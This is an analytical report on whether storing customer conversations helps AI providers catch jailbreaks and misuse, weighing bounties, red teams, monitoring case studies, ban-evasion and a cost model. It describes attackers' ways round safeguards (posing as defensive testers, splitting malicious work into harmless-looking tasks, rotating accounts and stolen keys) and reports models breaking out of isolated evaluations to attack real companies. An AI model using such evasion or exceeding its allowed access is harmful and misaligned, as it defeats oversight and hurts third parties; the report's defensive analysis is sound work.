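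| Bug bounties | Testers identify their own successes | Attacks that the prize rules don't reward, or that depend on stolen accounts |
| Internal red teams | Can produce many attacks quickly | Ideas that neither the staff nor their models have |
| Reports from partners | Come with an explanation and often a way to reproduce the attack | Anything the partner wasn't looking for |

Bug bounties can find jailbreaks before a model has customers, when there are no user logs to learn from. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack classifiers that the company had not yet released, so it could fix any flaws they found before criminals could use them. Bounties can also collect jailbreaks that are already circulating publicly, which Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* encourages people to report. But someone who has found a valuable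 jailbreak may prefer to sell it or keep using it.

Internal red teams are increasingly automated. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a classifier that trains continuously on new attacks that another AI system keeps developing. The classifier caught an average of 95% of unsafe content across nine sets of tests, more than any other classifier in the comparison. Generated attacks are limited because a model can't write good examples in a language it barely knows, as Sangfor's failure with one language shows.

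Partners report jailbreaks only when they choose to look for them and share what they find. After the Amazon report, Anthropic promised to set up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. This should shorten the delay after a report arrives, but it won't increase the number of reports.

Customer logs have the best chance of containing a technique that only criminals know. The provider also doesn't have to catch every criminal who uses it, because one example may be enough to retrain the classifier. Suppose a technique appears in 50 conversations, and a review has a 10% chance of recognising it in each. The chance of finding at least one example is

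1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%

If the technique appears in only two conversations, the chance of finding it at least once falls to 19%. The calculation is the same for a provider that keeps a random tenth of its conversations and recognises every jailbreak in them. A small sample may therefore be enough to learn about popular jailbreaks, and complete logs matter mostly for rare ones.

This is a problem for the 30-day rule, which matters most when a skilled group keeps a technique to itself. Such a group leaves few examples, and the calculation assumes that the reviewer has an independent chance of catching each one. But a technique that gets past the monitoring software once may get past it every time. Keeping the text would then help only if something else, such as a report from a victim, led the provider to search it again.

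None of these experiments compared a classifier trained on attacks from bounties, red teams and partners with one trained on the same attacks plus those found in customer logs. A provider could measure how much the logs add by testing both classifiers on attacks recorded the following month. Anthropic could also use its bounty to measure how many attacks its monitoring misses, since testing the monitoring is one of the bounty's stated aims. When a tester reports a successful jailbreak, the company can check whether its systems had already detected it.

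## What monitoring of deployed systems has caught, and how quickly

Monitoring has stopped real attackers who were using Claude. Where the timing is known, stopping them often took weeks, and some attackers had already broken into several organisations by then. At least one banned operator returned within days. The published cases are good evidence that stored conversations help a provider investigate misuse, but much weaker evidence that storing them makes attacks fail.

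### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic reported in November that the operators had told Claude they worked for a legitimate security company and were doing defensive testing. They had also used a decomposition attack, splitting the work into small tasks that each looked harmless.

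A group tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded with a few. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary security-testing tools, and the agent ran commands and made many decisions on its own.

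Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. That is fairly quick for an investigation of a foreign intelligence operation, but slow compared with an AI agent that can work all night. The ten days also don't include the time before Anthropic detected the attack. Anthropic said the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, which implies that the operators had done a lot by then, presumably including some of the break-ins.

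### Weeks of access, hours to do damage

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they may have lasted longer than ordinary misuse. It rarely gives both a start date and a ban date, but some durations are clear enough to compare:

| Operation | Known duration | What the operators did |
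|---|---|---|
| Commercial fake-news network run from France | At least 11 weeks | Published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites |
| Hacktivist targeting European political organisations | About a month | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Thieves linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group | About three weeks on one stolen key | Broke into a French retail chain and attacked other organisations |
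| Researcher working on bird flu in an unsupported region | Several weeks | Exchanged thousands of messages with Claude |
| Network of fake dating apps | At least two weeks | Used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people |

Anthropic doesn't say which operation ran longest, but the fake-news network is a good candidate. Its sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic disrupted it in December at the earliest, at least 11 weeks later. The delay could have been in noticing the network or in acting on it. Anthropic says it caught the network early, since the articles had not yet attracted a real audience.

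Early detection is harder when the attacker is stealing data. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the thieves went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. In another, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A review that takes a week would come too late for these victims, but it can protect later ones. The hacktivist, for example, had 28 more targets, and the ban may have protected some of them.

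Banning a user also doesn't undo what they have already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local computers with a local model, so it kept working after Anthropic closed his account. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket before Anthropic banned the group. The test apparently failed, but the group had already built simulation tools that it could use without Claude.

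### How Anthropic found the attackers

Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in the report from outside tips. Researchers who track the Russian Wagner Group reported one, and OpenAI warned Anthropic about the other after seeing someone return to OpenAI's platform. Anthropic found the other seven through its own detection systems and investigations. This suggests that its monitoring works fairly often without outside help, although the report cannot include operations that nobody found.

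A block by a live classifier can also lead to an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier had already stopped all the related exchanges, but Anthropic kept investigating because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

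Several cases would have been hard to recognise from a single exchange. The dating apps' instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed the deception or how the apps made money. An Iranian malware developer split his projects into innocent-looking web development tasks. Claude refused nine of his ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when he spread the work over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gave this difficulty of recognising misuse from a single exchange as a reason for storing data.

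Conversation text also helped Anthropic identify people. Three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but their users repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation. Account metadata would probably not have revealed this. Anthropic does use metadata to find the networks of fake accounts through which many attackers reach Claude. It says its general checks for account abuse often shut down accounts like those the dating apps used, without anyone having to understand the scam.

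The report describes one search that clearly used 30 days of records. Anthropic examined activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that safe access to advanced biology requires data retention as well as checks on who the user is. The search shows that a month of records can help a provider understand what its users are doing. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the efforts it stopped, or how many it would have found with only a week of records.

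### Banned users who came back

Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed its traffic. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

The platform used a zero-data-retention (ZDR) service to hide its users' conversations, and it kept reaching Claude through companies with ZDR after the bans. This is the best evidence so far that some people who want to avoid detection value ZDR. It also shows that vetting customers has limits when they give other people access. Anthropic still learned a lot about the platform, perhaps because the platform's developers also used Claude through ordinary accounts outside the ZDR service.

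Larger organisations can prepare for bans. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used Claude's answers to train its own models, a practice called distillation. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Even a one-person operation in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. The earlier example of an attacker with 20 accounts was therefore realistic, and may have been too favourable to the provider.

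Stolen keys make replacement easier still. One Russian-speaking group broke into an AI company's testing system, stole its keys and automatically switched to them for further attacks. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Each successful attack could give the group another key, so cancelling one would have delayed it only until it found the next.

Blocking sometimes changed attackers' behaviour more than banning did. The bird-flu researcher used only older, weaker models because the classifiers on newer ones blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that the help he got was mostly clerical. The chikungunya platform started sending biology questions to other companies' models, so it got less help from Claude but could still get answers elsewhere.

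These examples probably make bans look less effective than they are, because Anthropic may report on users who return after a ban but has nothing more to find from those who give up. To know how often bans work, Anthropic would have to estimate what share of banned users come back, including those it fails to recognise.

### The 832 accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added the points instead of multiplying them so that someone who had built malware but not yet used it would still get a meaningful score.

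About 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. This is encouraging, because a provider that catches someone writing malware may be able to ban them before they attack anyone.

But attackers may be giving providers less warning. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. More of the attackers wanted help with live operations, such as finding accounts on a victim's network and copying data out automatically. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

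The study also gives some support for keeping text. The number of techniques an attacker used correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27). GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers, but got the maximum score because it combined them into a largely automatic attack. A provider that only counted suspicious requests could easily have given it too low a priority.

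However, this compares attackers with each other, so it doesn't show that a provider needs text to distinguish attackers from honest customers, which is what a detector has to do. The researchers also chose accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail, so cases that Anthropic solved with metadata alone were less likely to be included.

Total ban figures are even harder to interpret. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, for reasons that could include breaking its usage policy, terms of service or regional restrictions (Anthropic, 2026). The total doesn't show how many of those users had jailbroken Claude, for how long, or whether they got any answers before they were banned.

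Figures broken down by detection method are more useful. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known abuse material. A provider can do this when a user uploads the file, without storing any conversations. If Anthropic published a similar breakdown for cyberattacks, it would show how many bans depended on stored text.

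### Almost no known misuse of Fable and Mythos

Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos, and it was a case of distillation. That case appears to involve Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities. Zhipu gave up on Fable after its safeguards made the answers less useful, then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because Zhipu's employees thought those had weaker safeguards.

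There may have been a second case. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions White House claims that the Chinese company Moonshot distilled Fable. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of a large distillation campaign, but says most of the requests Moonshot relayed in one ten-day period went to Opus models. Anthropic may have missed some use of Fable, or the White House may be wrong.

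Finding so little misuse is good news, but it is weak evidence about data retention. Fable was publicly available for only about nine of the roughly 39 weeks that the report covers, because it launched in June and then spent more than two weeks offline. The commentator thezvi also refers to its relatively low adoption. If misuse typically takes weeks to find, a report published on 10 September might not include some operations that began in July or August.

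Fable also had stronger classifiers than earlier models, and Anthropic credits the models' safeguards with greatly reducing their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The Zhipu case supports this explanation, since the company reportedly left because the answers got worse, and there is no sign that it left because Anthropic was storing its prompts. Retention may have discouraged others, but people who never tried to misuse Fable wouldn't appear in the report.

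Finally, monitoring finds only the misuse it can recognise. If a group had a private jailbreak that looked like normal programming, monitoring would find nothing, just as it would if the group didn't exist. Anthropic could make its finding more convincing by having testers secretly misuse Fable through ordinary customer accounts and reporting how many of the testers its monitoring caught.

### Transcripts that nobody had checked

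Contractors used Claude for eleven months without its biology classifiers, and this case is the clearest example of how stored text can help after a safeguard fails. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but The Next Web reports that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even someone seeking help with a known type of weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

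After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate red teaming. Employees read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-team conversations. They found a handful that could have had harmless or harmful uses, but nothing clearly concerning.

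The review narrowed 133 million exchanges to 92 conversations for people to read. Its reassuring result depends on Sonnet 5 correctly identifying dangerous biology.

The transcripts had been available throughout, but nobody had searched them for this problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February listed offline monitoring as a safeguard alongside the live classifiers while the gap was still open. The company later admitted that it had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and raised its assessment of February's danger from very low to low. If a contractor had obtained help with a weapon in June 2025, the review would have come almost a year afterward.

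In another incident on the same platforms, Anthropic responded quickly but learned of the problem only through an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used it for models outside their assigned work. One was Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use without blocking by biology classifiers. The route was open for several weeks, including about two for Mythos Preview. After receiving the tip in April 2026, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes. It then reviewed the logs and, according to thezvi, considered the risk low.

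Anthropic was also slow to notice problems in its own tests. Between April and July 2026, some of its models attacked real companies' systems during security evaluations that should have been isolated from the internet. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

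Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts of its own tests and found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Customers' privacy presumably didn't limit what the company could store or read from these tests, yet it missed the attacks for months before it started looking. Storing more customer data would not have fixed this, because Anthropic lacked an automatic search for the right warning signs.

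### Treating a ban as a cost

Bans can reduce misuse even if attackers come back, because each new account takes time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate this reduction. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. In the paper, a hypothetical developer pays red teamers to get around its safeguards and measures how much effort this takes. The developer then puts the result into a model that estimates how many attackers the extra effort would discourage and how much harm the rest might do.

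In such a model, a ban counts as extra effort. Suppose that finding a jailbreak takes W hours of work, each account lasts L hours before the provider closes it, and getting a new one takes c hours. The total time is then about

T = W + c(W/L − 1)

The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final 2026 classifier system took 30 hours to find. If each account lasts three hours, an attacker needs nine replacements to work that long. If a reseller can supply each one in ten minutes, the total rises to 31.5 hours. If the provider checks identities carefully and each new account takes 16 hours of work, the total is 174 hours.

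Better monitoring would shorten the life of each account. If accounts lasted 90 minutes, the attacker would need 19 replacements. The attack would take about 33 hours in total with the reseller, but 334 hours with the strict identity checks. So faster detection delays an attacker much more when accounts are hard to replace. A provider with weak identity checks might gain more from strengthening them than from better log analysis.

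The numbers in this example are illustrative, apart from the 30 hours. The example assumes that the attacker has to do all the work personally, and a ban would do little against someone who buys a finished jailbreak. The formula also assumes that the attacker loses no progress when an account closes, so it may understate how effective bans are when the attacker has to rebuild a long conversation.

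Clymer and colleagues' approach also depends on demanding assumptions. The red teamers have to be at least as capable as the attackers they represent, and the developer has to estimate, with little data, how many people would attempt serious harm and how long they would persist. The developer also has to keep updating its estimates after release, because one public jailbreak could cut the time an attacker needs from weeks to minutes. Monitoring real traffic could improve these estimates by showing how quickly banned users return and what they try next.

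### A test with retention on and off

No published study appears to have compared attack success with data retention on and off. Anthropic's policy change in June 2026 doesn't allow that comparison, because the company introduced the 30-day retention rule together with a new model, Fable, and much stricter classifiers. Any difference in attack success between Fable and an older model could come from any of these three changes. Anthropic also shut Fable off three days after introducing it.

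A provider could run a fair test by randomly dividing red teamers into three groups and giving them all the same model, live classifiers and harmful tasks. In the first group, it would never ban anyone. In the second, it would ban people based only on metadata and counts of blocked requests. In the third, it would also base bans on analysis of stored conversations. Anyone banned would have to wait a fixed time for a new account.

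The provider would then compare the share of harmful tasks each group completed, and how many they completed before their first ban. The difference between the last two groups would show how much the text adds. The provider could also test the 30-day period by giving some red teamers several weeks and deleting their older conversations after different intervals. Anthropic already runs bounties with hundreds of participants, but participants have apparently kept their accounts after being blocked, so Anthropic would have to start banning them.
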